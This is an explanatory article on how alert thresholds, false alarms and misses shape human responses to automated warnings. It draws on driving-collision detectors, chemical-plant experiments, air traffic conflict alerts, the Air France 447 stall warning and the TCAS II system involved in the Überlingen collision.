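*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) points out that even a sensitive car collision-warning system with few false alarms can have a low predictive value, because collisions are so rare. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes that this is true even of very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

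The same alarm can therefore seem reliable in one place and useless in another. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, simulated a chemical plant whose alarm had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. When they raised the share of faulty containers from 5% to 80% without changing the alarm's technical properties, the alarm's predictive value rose from 0.10 to 0.90.

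Test results can mislead for the same reason. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the dashcam company Nexar that predicts collisions from dashcam video. Its test set contains 672 clips of crashes and near-crashes and 672 clips of normal driving. On such a set, about three-quarters of a model's alerts would be correct if it caught nearly every emergency but gave a false alarm in a third of the safe clips. Almost all of the same model's alerts would be false on the road, because emergencies are rare there.

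Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) explain in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that as events become rarer, the predictive value of an alert falls but that of silence tends to rise. In the driving example, only about one silent minute in a million is dangerous. Much of this reliability comes from the rarity of danger, since a switched-off system would also be right in 9,999 minutes out of 10,000.

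### Weighing misses against false alarms

An alert system may be worth having even if 99% of its alerts are false, because a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability of the event given the current evidence, and assume that correct decisions do no harm.

- If the system alerts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm.
- If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × cost of a miss.

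Alerting is cheaper when the second figure is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, a rational designer would accept up to 1,000 false alarms to avoid one miss. The alert should therefore sound when the probability of a real hazard exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The cyclist, at 0.63, is far above this threshold.

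Meyer and Kuchar give an equivalent rule for how strong the evidence must be, which divides the odds against danger by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the odds against danger are 9,999 to 1 and a miss is 1,000 times worse, the result is about 10, so the alert should sound when the reading is at least ten times as likely in danger as in safety.

The table applies these costs to the detector from the driving example over ten million minutes of driving, with its sensitivity held at 4.65. One unit is the cost of one false alarm.

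| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 1% | 110,000 |
| Middle | 970 | 30 | 27,900 | 3% | 57,900 |
| High | 825 | 175 | 1,000 | 45% | 176,000 |

The middle threshold has close to the lowest possible cost, although 97% of its alerts are false. Drivers would probably prefer the high threshold, which gives far fewer false alarms, but it costs three times as much because it misses 175 events.

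These results depend on someone deciding how much weight to give a miss. Some engineers set a limit on false alarms instead. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025), for example, aims to predict as many accidents as possible, as early as possible, while keeping the false-alarm rate within an acceptable limit. Choosing the limit still implies a weight for misses, without requiring anyone to state it.

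### What the cost rule leaves out

People change their behaviour after false alarms, and may respond slowly to the next alert or ignore it. The rule does not account for this, because it assumes that people respond to every alert in the same way.

Even a modest drop in how often drivers respond to alerts can reverse the ranking in the table. If drivers act on every alert at the high threshold but ignore more than about one in eight at the middle one, the high threshold becomes the better choice. If they ignore half the alerts at the middle threshold, 515 dangerous events there go without a response instead of 30.

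The rule also treats the alert as the final decision, although supervisors often have evidence of their own. Meyer and Kuchar calculated how well a person and an alert could perform together if the person weighted each source correctly. When both have a sensitivity of 1, their best combined sensitivity is only about 1.3. If the person's sensitivity stays at 1 and the alert's is 0.5, the combination reaches 1.08, hardly better than the person alone. If the alert's sensitivity is 2, the combination reaches 2.06, so the person adds little.

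People who trust a weak alert too much can do worse than they would without it. The calculation also assumes that the person's information and the system's are independent, given whether danger is present. A low sun that blinds both the driver and the camera breaks that assumption, so the alert would probably help less than calculated.

Another omission is the option of waiting. A system that stays silent now can measure again a moment later. *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* (Winder and Kuchar, 2004) bases its design method on a mathematical framework for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. In such a framework, waiting has its own value because the evidence may improve, but it also leaves the supervisor less time to act.

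### Early warning or accurate warning

Suppose a car's software predicts that an object will pass 10 metres to one side, and its estimate of the object's sideways speed has a standard error of 1 m/s. Over 10 seconds, this gives a standard error of 10 metres in the predicted position, so a collision is only one standard deviation from the prediction. Over 3 seconds, the standard error is 3 metres, so a collision is more than three standard deviations away.

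If passing within 1 metre counts as a collision, its probability is about 5% 10 seconds beforehand and about 0.1% 3 seconds beforehand. If a collision is harmful enough to justify an alert at any probability above 0.1%, the system should alert at 10 seconds, although 95% of such alerts would be false. Waiting until 3 seconds would avoid most of these false alarms but give a driver in real danger 7 seconds less to respond.

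Real predictions have other sources of error. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, an MIT thesis on forward collision warnings, Jones (2007) notes that sensors become less accurate with distance and that other road users change what they are doing. A car on a bend may also point briefly at a roadside object, and a simple system would predict a collision and sound an alert even though the driver was about to steer past.

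Jones also calculated how much warning a driver needs. At 60 mph (97 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes hard needs an alert at least 3.2 seconds before reaching a stopped object. A distracted driver who takes 3 seconds to respond needs nearly 5 seconds of warning. If there is room to steer around the object, the driver needs about 0.6 seconds less. Distracted drivers, who most need an alert, therefore also need it earliest, when the prediction is least accurate.

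Goldshmidt and colleagues measured this trade-off by training versions of their model to treat the last 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds of video before a collision as dangerous. Lengthening the window from 1 to 2 seconds raised the average warning time from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds and the hit rate from 90% to 96%, but lowered the share of alerts that were true from 79% to 74%. They preferred 1.5 seconds, which gave 3.9 seconds of warning and a hit rate of 94%, with 78.5% of alerts true.

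A long warning time can be a bad sign. On Nexar's clips, two older models gave average warnings of more than 9 seconds but were barely better than chance, if at all, at telling dangerous clips from safe ones. An alarm that sounded at a random early point in every clip would have an equally long warning time. Ten people with defensive-driving certificates marked when they would have started to act in 726 collisions, and their median was only 1.7 seconds before impact.

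### Kuchar's curve

An ROC curve shows how well a system detects danger, but not whether anyone can still avoid it. According to Hansman's MIT lecture slides, *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, an ROC curve is adequate for hazards inside a machine, such as an engine fire or low oil pressure. With traffic, terrain or weather, the outcome also depends on how the hazard moves and how the supervisor responds.

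The aerospace engineer James Kuchar devised the system operating characteristic curve, which compares what would happen with and without an alert at each possible threshold. An alert is successful if no collision follows it and unnecessary if the supervisor would have avoided the collision anyway, so the same alert can be both. Kuchar's unnecessary alerts include false alarms and nuisance alerts, which warn of real hazards the supervisor has already seen.

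For example, Hansman includes a distribution of drivers' response times in which the most common value is 1.07 seconds and the dispersion is 0.49. If the dispersion is the standard deviation of the logarithm, about 26% of drivers respond within 1 second, 78% within 2 seconds and 95% within 3 seconds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 drivers get within 3 seconds of the last moment when braking could prevent a crash. Without an alert, 40 would crash and 60 would brake in time. Many of those 60 would brake early, so only 57 of the 100 drivers would get within 2 seconds of that moment, and 44 within 1 second.

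| Time of alert before the last moment for braking | Alerts | Unnecessary alerts | Collisions prevented | Probability that an alert is unnecessary | Probability that an alert is successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 100 | 60 | 38 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 2 seconds | 57 | 17 | 31 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 1 second | 44 | 4 | 11 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

The last two columns give three points on Kuchar's curve, which plots successful alerts against unnecessary ones. Alerting at 3 seconds instead of 2 prevents seven more collisions but adds 43 unnecessary alerts. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than an unnecessary alert, the extra second is easily justified, provided drivers keep responding to the alerts.

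An ideal system would be at the top left, where every alert is both necessary and successful. On the diagonal, drivers are as likely to avoid a collision without the alert as with it. Below the diagonal, alerts cause more collisions than they prevent, perhaps by distracting drivers during a difficult manoeuvre. *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) applies the method to cars, where designers can use it to compare sensors or see whether braking or swerving works better.

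Unnecessary alerts are hard to count in real life. Once an alert has sounded, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, as Winder and Kuchar (2000) explain in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*. Engineers have to estimate that outcome with a model of how people and vehicles behave, so the curve's accuracy depends on the model's.

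Winder and Kuchar also describe a different way to time an alert, which researchers at MIT developed for aircraft approaching parallel runways. The system waits while the pilot still has a safe way out, and alerts when the probability of a collision during the escape manoeuvre reaches 0.001. This is the risk that remains even if the pilot responds, whereas the 0.1% threshold from the cost rule refers to the probability of harm if nobody acts.

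### Alerting in stages

Designers can also divide an alert into an early, quiet stage and a later, urgent one. According to Hansman, for example, terrain warnings in aircraft give a caution about 45 seconds ahead and a command to pull up at about 22 seconds. The early stage gives a distracted supervisor time to look up, and the system can wait for better evidence before it issues the urgent alert.

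An early, quiet cue justifies a lower threshold than a loud alarm only if its quietness reduces the harm of a false alarm by a larger proportion than the later, urgent alert reduces the harm of a miss. A quiet cue is less annoying when it is wrong, which favors a lower threshold. But missing the chance to give it also does less harm, because the urgent alert may still come in time. If both harms fell to a tenth, weighing them against each other would give the same threshold.

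Jones tested staged alerts in a driving simulator, with hazards that would cause a collision if the driver did nothing. Some drivers had only a late alert, while others also had an early one, with or without the hazard's location. The drivers with early alerts tended to respond sooner and more consistently, and those who were also shown the location avoided more hazards than drivers who had only the late alert. Jones argues that people will tolerate more unnecessary alerts if they can see what caused them, which is a reason to show the location even when the hazard turns out to be harmless.

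Serious hazards are much rarer on the road than in the simulator, so an early alert stage would be wrong far more often, and drivers would have much longer to learn to ignore it.

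## How do false alarms and missed events change what people do?

People may stop responding to alerts after repeated false alarms. If they find that a system misses events, they may stop assuming that all is well when it is silent. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished between compliance, which means taking the action an alert indicates when it sounds, and reliance, which means carrying on without checking while the alert is silent. He predicted that false alarms would mainly reduce compliance and misses would mainly reduce reliance.

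The prediction makes sense if people judge alerts and silences separately. Suppose a smoke alarm often sounds for burnt toast but has never missed a fire. Its owner has good reason to doubt it when it sounds, but no reason to check for smoke when it is quiet.

Designers setting an alert threshold need to know whether Meyer was right. If he was, a low threshold makes people slower to respond to alerts but leaves them free to do other work in between. If false alarms also make people check during silences, a low threshold takes up their attention between alerts too.

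### One kind of error at a time

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the prediction on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. One group had no help, and the others had a voice alert that was either perfect, prone only to false alarms or prone only to misses. Each imperfect alert was right on 48 of 80 trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

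| Measure | No alert | Perfect alert | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any alert or failure (lower is better) | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Sensitivity (d′) in detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond on trials with a true alert | 0.91 (same trials, no alert) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

The table swaps the report's first two tracking figures because, as printed, they contradict its description of the perfect alert as the better of the two.

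Students whose alert missed some failures behaved as Meyer predicted. They responded to true alerts as fast as students whose alert was perfect. But they tracked the target less well, because they were watching the gauge for failures the alert might miss. They caught 95% of the failures it missed.

False alarms harmed performance more than predicted. With a system that gave false alarms but never missed a failure, students took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as they did with a perfect system. They also tracked the target badly before any alert had sounded, even though they could safely have ignored the gauge until then.

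The false-alarm group heard an alert on 72 of the 80 trials, always 5 to 12 seconds into the trial. A student who expects an alert within seconds, and knows it may be false, has good reason to start reading the gauge early. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation and two others. The frequent voice alerts may have been disruptive in themselves, or people may notice false alarms more than misses and so come to distrust the whole system. On a road where alerts are hours apart, nobody could prepare for the next one by looking early.

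False alarms clearly reduce compliance, but it is less certain that they also reduce reliance, because results conflict. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots complied less with an air traffic alert as it became more prone to false alarms, but got better at a tracking task that stood in for flying. A dissertation by Colcombe instead reports more tracking error when false alarms were more common.

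### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

In Dixon's experiment, the gauge was always in view. In many real systems, a supervisor has to look for the evidence behind an alert, or has no evidence to check. Manzey and colleagues compared these situations in four experiments, in which a total of 256 participants played the operator of a chemical plant.

About six containers a minute passed a control station. For each one, a green light or a red alarm came on, and the participant had 5 seconds to send the container for reworking or let it through. Meanwhile, the participant did mental arithmetic to order chemicals. A right decision about a container earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and each correct order earned 1.5.

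As in the plant simulation in the last section, the alarm's predictive value varied only with the share of faulty containers. In the five groups, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Green lights were right less often as the share of true alarms rose, at 98%, 93%, 86%, 72% and 41% in the same groups. Participants practised on 100 containers and then saw the exact figures.

The table shows how people most often responded to an alarm in the group where few alarms were true and in a group where most were.

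| Experiment | Participants | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | 10% of alarms true | 70% of alarms true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No checking possible | Ordering | Ignored it | Obeyed it |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Ordering | Checked it | Checked it |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Ordering | Checked it | Checked it |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | Ordering and changing coolant | Ignored it | Obeyed it |

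In the first experiment, participants had only the alarm to go on and could not check whether it was true. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 people obeyed almost all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 people ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 obeyed some and ignored others, and three obeyed every alarm. Researchers call ignoring alarms because many are false the cry-wolf effect.

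When most alarms are false and a person cannot tell which are true, obeying some of them does worse than ignoring them all. If 30% of alarms are true, someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time. Someone who obeys a random 30% of them, a strategy psychologists call probability matching, is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). In the group whose alarms were true 30% of the time, people who mixed their responses obeyed 47% of alarms on average, which would make them right about half the time.

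Ignoring alarms was therefore rational in this game, and it left more time for ordering chemicals. It was rational only because a miss carried the same penalty as a false alarm. If a miss were 1,000 times worse, as in the earlier driving example, the best strategy would be to obey every alarm even if only one in ten were true. Manzey and colleagues recommend giving operators binding instructions to respond to every alarm when misses are much worse than false alarms and checking is impossible.

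Wiczorek and Manzey's 2010 paper on the same simulated plant appears to describe the same 56 people, so it is not separate confirmation.

In the second experiment, participants could check a container by opening a menu, selecting the container and waiting 2 seconds for an image of the heat inside it. The image was always accurate. Each check took about 8 seconds in total, and participants could not order chemicals during that time.

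The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even in the group where 90% of alarms were false, nobody ignored as many as 90% of them. The frequent false alarms led participants in that group to check almost every alarm, so they made the right decision 98% of the time. In the group where 70% of alarms were true, participants obeyed more alarms without checking and were right only 82% of the time.

The researchers had expected people to check most when an alarm was equally likely to be true or false, and to stop checking when nearly all alarms were true or nearly all were false. When 90% of alarms were true, many people did skip the check and accept a 10% risk of reworking a good container. But when only 10% were true, they would not accept the same risk of letting a bad container through, although either mistake lost them the same number of points.

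In the third experiment, people had to check pressure as well as temperature, which lengthened each check to about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same. Only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

In the fourth experiment, participants also had to change the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. This extra work brought back the cry-wolf effect. When 10% of alarms were true, participants ignored most of them, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. When 70% were true, participants obeyed most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most common response only in the groups where 30% or 50% of alarms were true.

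A busy supervisor may stop using the details behind an alert even if they are available and perfectly accurate. The amount of other work had a larger effect than the length of the check.

These were short sessions with students, and obeying an alarm took only a few clicks. In a real plant, responding to an alarm can take a lot of work, which would probably make people less willing to obey without checking.

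### The cost of detail on demand

The second experiment supports pairing an alert with details that a supervisor can open when needed. The alert signals when to look, and the details help the supervisor reject false alarms without ignoring true ones. The supervisor doesn't have to read continuously, as they would with a live view of the computation.

The check still takes time. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, participants did nearly a fifth less of their other work in the second experiment, completing about 61 orders on average compared with 75 in the first.

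A rough calculation suggests that many of these checks lost people more points than they gained. In the first experiment, people in those groups completed an order about every 10 seconds, so an 8-second check lost them roughly 1.1 points' worth of orders. A check guaranteed the 2 points for a right decision. When 10% of alarms were true, ignoring an alarm earned 1.6 points on average (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2), so checking gained only 0.4. When half were true, a guess earned nothing on average, so checking gained the full 2 points. A 14-second check lost about 2 points, the most a check could gain. People kept checking, presumably because they felt that missing a faulty container was worse than the scoring implied.

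In a real plant, they would often be right. But checking every alert takes a lot of time when danger is rare. If one alert in ten is true, a supervisor who spends 8 seconds checking each one spends 80 seconds per real event. If one in 100 is true, as with the driving detector described earlier, it takes more than 13 minutes.

The check also delays the response to a true alert. An operator with several minutes to act can take 8 seconds to check, but the same check would leave a driver who has only 8 seconds no time to respond. When time is that short, the evidence has to be where the supervisor is already looking, so that they can check it at a glance. Unlike a menu of sensor data, the box around a pedestrian on the windscreen comes close to this.

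The evidence also has to let people tell whether the system is right. The heat image was always accurate and easy to read, so anyone who opened it knew the answer. The bar graphs in the drone experiment were harder to check and did not help students catch more wrong advice.

### Why air traffic controllers don't seem to cry wolf

Laboratory studies had found the cry-wolf effect well before Manzey's experiments. Getty and colleagues found in 1995 that people responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true but slowly when only 25% were. In the same year, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how often they were true, and about a tenth responded to all or none.

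Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed radar tracks around 495 of these alerts from working control centres in the United States, and 45% of the alerts were false. At centres with more false alerts, controllers left more alerts without a response. But the researchers found no evidence that they were ignoring true alerts or responding to them more slowly. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

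A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), gives very similar figures of 497 alerts from five facilities, 47% of them false. It also reports that facilities with more false alerts did not have more cases in which aircraft came too close together.

The most likely explanation is that controllers can already see the aircraft on radar, so they can judge an alert without opening a menu and often notice the conflict before the software alerts them. Their situation resembles Manzey's second experiment, except that checking an alert takes much less effort. Controllers are also professionals who know that a miss could lead to a mid-air collision, whereas student participants lost only 2 points for a miss.

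The alerts were also true more often than the worst ones in the laboratory. The share of true alerts ranged from 42% to 72%, all above the 39% at which Getty and colleagues still found quick responses. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. The analysis could also have missed a small effect because it had data from only five facilities.

A much less reliable system does seem to change what controllers do. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li examined 315 conflict alerts from West African upper airspace over 11 months. Three experienced controllers judged 313 of them (99.4%) false. In 258 cases, the software failed to merge an aircraft's radar signal with the position the aircraft was broadcasting, so it displayed one aircraft at two positions. It then warned of a conflict involving an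 aircraft that did not exist.

When Diack and colleagues surveyed 26 controllers there, 73% said they usually analysed an alert before acknowledging it, but 27% said they simply suppressed it. Nearly three-quarters also said the false alerts increased their workload. No incident occurred in those 11 months, but only two alerts were valid, so suppressing alerts had little chance to cause harm.

Controllers may also need an alert most when it is hardest to check. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualize from the aircraft's paths, controllers relied on the system more but complied with its alerts less. They suggest designing the alert to help with those conflicts, since controllers can see the easy ones without help.

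### Graded alerts

A binary alert sounds the same whether the estimated likelihood of danger is barely above the threshold or close to certain. A graded alert, also called a likelihood alarm, has more than two states, such as amber for a possible danger and red for a probable one. It helps the supervisor quickly see which alerts to act on at once and which to check.

Suppose the driving detector from the last section gave a graded alert, using both its low and its high threshold. Over the same ten million minutes of driving, its alerts would divide as follows:

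| Alert | True alerts | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (above the high threshold) | 825 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Amber (between the two thresholds) | 165 | 98,990 | 0.17% |

Grading leaves the number of false alarms unchanged and puts nearly all of them in the amber state. Drivers can still trust red alerts, but only about one amber alert in 600 is true, so they will probably learn to ignore amber ones. A driver who ignores them misses 175 dangerous events, as many as with a binary alert at the high threshold, so the amber state is useful only if drivers still look when it comes on.

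Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded and binary alarms in a 2014 experiment, *Supporting attention allocation in multitask environments*. People with the graded alarm complied more with its alarms, made better decisions and did better on their second task. Being able to check the raw data improved decisions with both alarms, but checking worsened performance on the second task only with the binary alarm. A graded alarm with access to raw data worked best, probably because people checked only the doubtful cases.

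In McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 icing study, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulator approaches with a decision aid that detected ice and advised them how to respond. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw its current confidence, which changed during the flight. These pilots had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Reversing matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite recoveries.

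Other studies found little or no gain. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, reviews several of them:

- Sorkin and colleagues gave six students about 8,000 trials with either a binary or a four-state alert. The graded alert helped only when the students' main task, tracking with a joystick, was difficult.
- Fletcher and colleagues tested a graded display for spotting enemy submarines on a simulated radar. It changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target, but did not make them better at telling submarines from other objects.

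In Colcombe's dissertation, three-stage alerts also did not offset the harm from a lower threshold and the extra false alarms it caused.

The results are easier to reconcile if graded information is most useful to busy people, as suggested earlier. Graded information may also help when people have no other evidence. Manzey and colleagues give a cockpit icing alert as an example of a warning that the operator cannot check. If a pilot can't see the ice, the system's confidence is some of the best information available.

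### What people do while the alert is silent

An alert system is silent most of the time, so its effect on reliance may matter more than its effect on compliance. People seem to notice when silence becomes less dependable. In Manzey's second experiment, participants never checked green lights when 98% of them were right, but checked about 40% of them when 93% were right. In the fourth experiment, when participants had a third task, the same drop in reliability raised checking to only about 9%. Schuler's meta-analysis suggests that checking is more sensitive to the reliability of silence than to the reliability of alerts, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

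Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey used eye tracking to study how people adjust to imperfect alarms in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (2014). Sixty-five engineering students monitored engine gauges while doing two other tasks. Some had no alarm, and the rest had alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of failures. Students with an alarm monitored better than those without one. But those with the least reliable alarm had to put more effort into watching the gauges, and did relatively worse on one of the other tasks.

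The opposite problem arises when misses are rare. Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bailey and Scerbo gave people systems that were 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. The more reliable the system, the less likely people were to catch its misses and the longer they took to notice them. The problem persisted across three sessions of about 100 minutes each.

A more reliable alert can reduce the number of missed failures even if people monitor less carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 failures occur. An alert that catches 87% of them leaves 130, and an attentive person who catches 80% of those leaves 26. An alert that catches 99.7% leaves three, even if the person catches none. In a meta-analysis, Wickens and Dixon found the same general pattern, with people and automation together doing better as the automation became more reliable. Below about 70% reliability,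 people tended to do worse with the automation than without it.

This reasoning uses the average reliability of silence, which can differ greatly from its reliability at a particular moment. The crash of Air France flight 447 is an extreme example. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot who took over raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

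According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depended on the airflow angle, which the computers no longer treated as valid because the measured speed had fallen so low. When the pilot lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall, the measured speed rose, the angle became valid again and the warning returned.

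The stall warning would now mislead a pilot who took silence to mean safety, because it went silent after the pilot raised the nose and sounded when the pilot lowered it. On an ordinary flight, silence almost always means the aircraft isn't stalling, but at such a low measured airspeed it was no evidence of safety.

The silence may have made a correct action seem wrong when the pilots were already confused. It cannot explain the whole accident, because the crew had not recovered while the warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot had mentioned a stall. The BEA recommended that the European regulator review how stall warnings work in flight when measured speeds are very low.

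The stall warning was silent both when the system had found no stall and when it could no longer detect one. A separate indication that the warning was unavailable would have distinguished the two conditions. Likewise, in the cyclist example, a car whose camera is blinded by low sun should warn the driver that it cannot detect cyclists, because the driver may otherwise take silence to mean that the road is clear.

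## How do collision alerts in aircraft work?

When another aircraft comes dangerously close, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) gives airline pilots an instruction such as "Climb, climb", much like the command "Brake" in the cyclist example. The system gives no reason, and airlines train pilots to obey at once.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when controllers and pilots have failed to keep aircraft apart. A booklet by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces its origins to 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Several manufacturers had built collision avoidance systems by the early 1970s, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that these would give so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would stop believing them. After a collision over California in 1986, Congress required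 airliners with more than 30 seats to carry a version called TCAS II in US airspace, with the deadline eventually set at the end of 1993.

### From a radio reply to an instruction

TCAS II works independently of controllers and their radar. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, and each aircraft's transponder replies automatically, usually giving the aircraft's altitude. TCAS II works out the other aircraft's distance and direction from the reply. It uses a series of replies to estimate how fast the two aircraft are closing and how fast the other one is climbing or descending.

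The computer divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach, which engineers call tau. If the other aircraft is 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) away and closing at 240 knots (nautical miles per hour), tau is 2/240 of an hour, or 30 seconds. The computer does the same for altitude. Two aircraft 600 feet apart vertically and closing at 1,200 feet per minute will be level with each other in 30 seconds.

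When both times fall below a threshold, the pilot gets one of two alerts:

- A traffic advisory is a spoken "Traffic, traffic" with a highlighted symbol on a display. It prepares the pilot to look for the other aircraft and perhaps to manoeuvre.
- A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed.

The thresholds depend on the altitude of the pilot's own aircraft. The last column shows the system's target for vertical separation at closest approach.

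| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Separation sought (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 s | None | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 s | 20 s | 300 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 s | 25 s | 350 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 s | 30 s | 400 |
| 20,000 to 42,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 700 |

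If another aircraft were closing at 240 knots at 8,000 feet, the traffic advisory would sound when it was about 2.7 nautical miles away and the resolution advisory at about 1.7. The pilot would have the 15 seconds between the two advisories to look for the other aircraft. Longer thresholds would give more protection but also more unnecessary advisories, a tradeoff common to all alert thresholds.

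Time alone is a poor measure of danger when two aircraft are closing slowly. At half a nautical mile and a closing speed of 10 knots, tau is three minutes, but a small turn by either could cause a collision. TCAS II therefore also uses minimum distances. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, an aircraft within 0.55 nautical miles can set off a resolution advisory however slowly it is closing. A similar rule covers aircraft that are close in altitude.

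To choose an instruction, the computer projects both flight paths and compares a climb with a descent. According to FAA slides, if both would give enough separation, it picks the one that does not take the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude.

Under the international standard, the projection assumes that the pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds of the first resolution advisory, and within 2.5 seconds of any later change to the instruction. A normal climb or descent instruction calls for a rate of 1,500 feet per minute.

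With 25 seconds' warning, a pilot in level flight who responds after 5 seconds climbs about 460 feet before closest approach, allowing for the time it takes to build up vertical speed. A pilot who responds after 10 seconds climbs only about 335 feet, which is less than the system's 350-foot target at that altitude. In the lowest altitude band with resolution advisories, the target is 300 feet, but even a pilot who responds after 5 seconds climbs only about 210 feet. The remaining separation must already exist between the aircraft or come from the other aircraft's manoeuvre.

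If both aircraft have TCAS II, their computers exchange radio messages so that one pilot climbs while the other descends. If both computers select the same direction at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a fixed identification number, reverses its selection.

### What the pilot never sees

Most of this calculation stays hidden.

| Stage | What the computer does | What the pilot gets |
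|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Sends signals and discards stray or reflected replies | Nothing |
| Tracking | Estimates distance, direction, altitude and closing speeds | A symbol with the other aircraft's relative altitude |
| First test | Compares the times and distances with the traffic thresholds | "Traffic, traffic" and a highlighted symbol |
| Second test | Applies the shorter thresholds and checks whether the aircraft will pass well to one side | Nothing, unless the test finds a threat |
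| Choice | Compares a climb with a descent and agrees a direction with the other aircraft | "Climb, climb" and the vertical speeds to fly and to avoid |

The pilot does not see tau, the thresholds, the projected paths or the exchange with the other aircraft. Checking them would take up much of the 5 seconds in which the pilot should start to climb. Pilots therefore have to learn in training to trust the instruction.

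Airlines tested the system before asking pilots to rely on it. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on ordinary passenger flights with its displays hidden from the pilots, while observers assessed the advisories. Pilots used the displays in a later trial of about 1,200 hours.

According to the FAA, safety studies estimated that TCAS II would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, but also cause a few. Those estimates depend on accurate altitude reports and on pilots responding as assumed in the calculation.

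Engineers had expected most avoidance manoeuvres to need less than 300 feet, but early experience showed that pilots often climbed or descended much further, which disrupted other traffic. Some pilots also responded to the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster when they should have slowed their climb or descent. The current version of the system replaces that instruction with "Level off, level off", which states the result the pilot has to achieve.

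### Überlingen: when the controller disagrees

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter, both equipped with TCAS II, were on crossing paths at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Traffic advisories sounded in both cockpits 50 seconds before the aircraft collided, according to the 2004 report by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

Seven seconds later, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. After another seven seconds, the Tupolev's crew got a resolution advisory to climb, and the Boeing's crew got one to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, but a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

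The controller's instruction could have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The controller did not know about the advisories because his screen did not show them. The Tupolev's pilots could not judge their advisory in isolation because it was part of a plan that also required the Boeing to descend.

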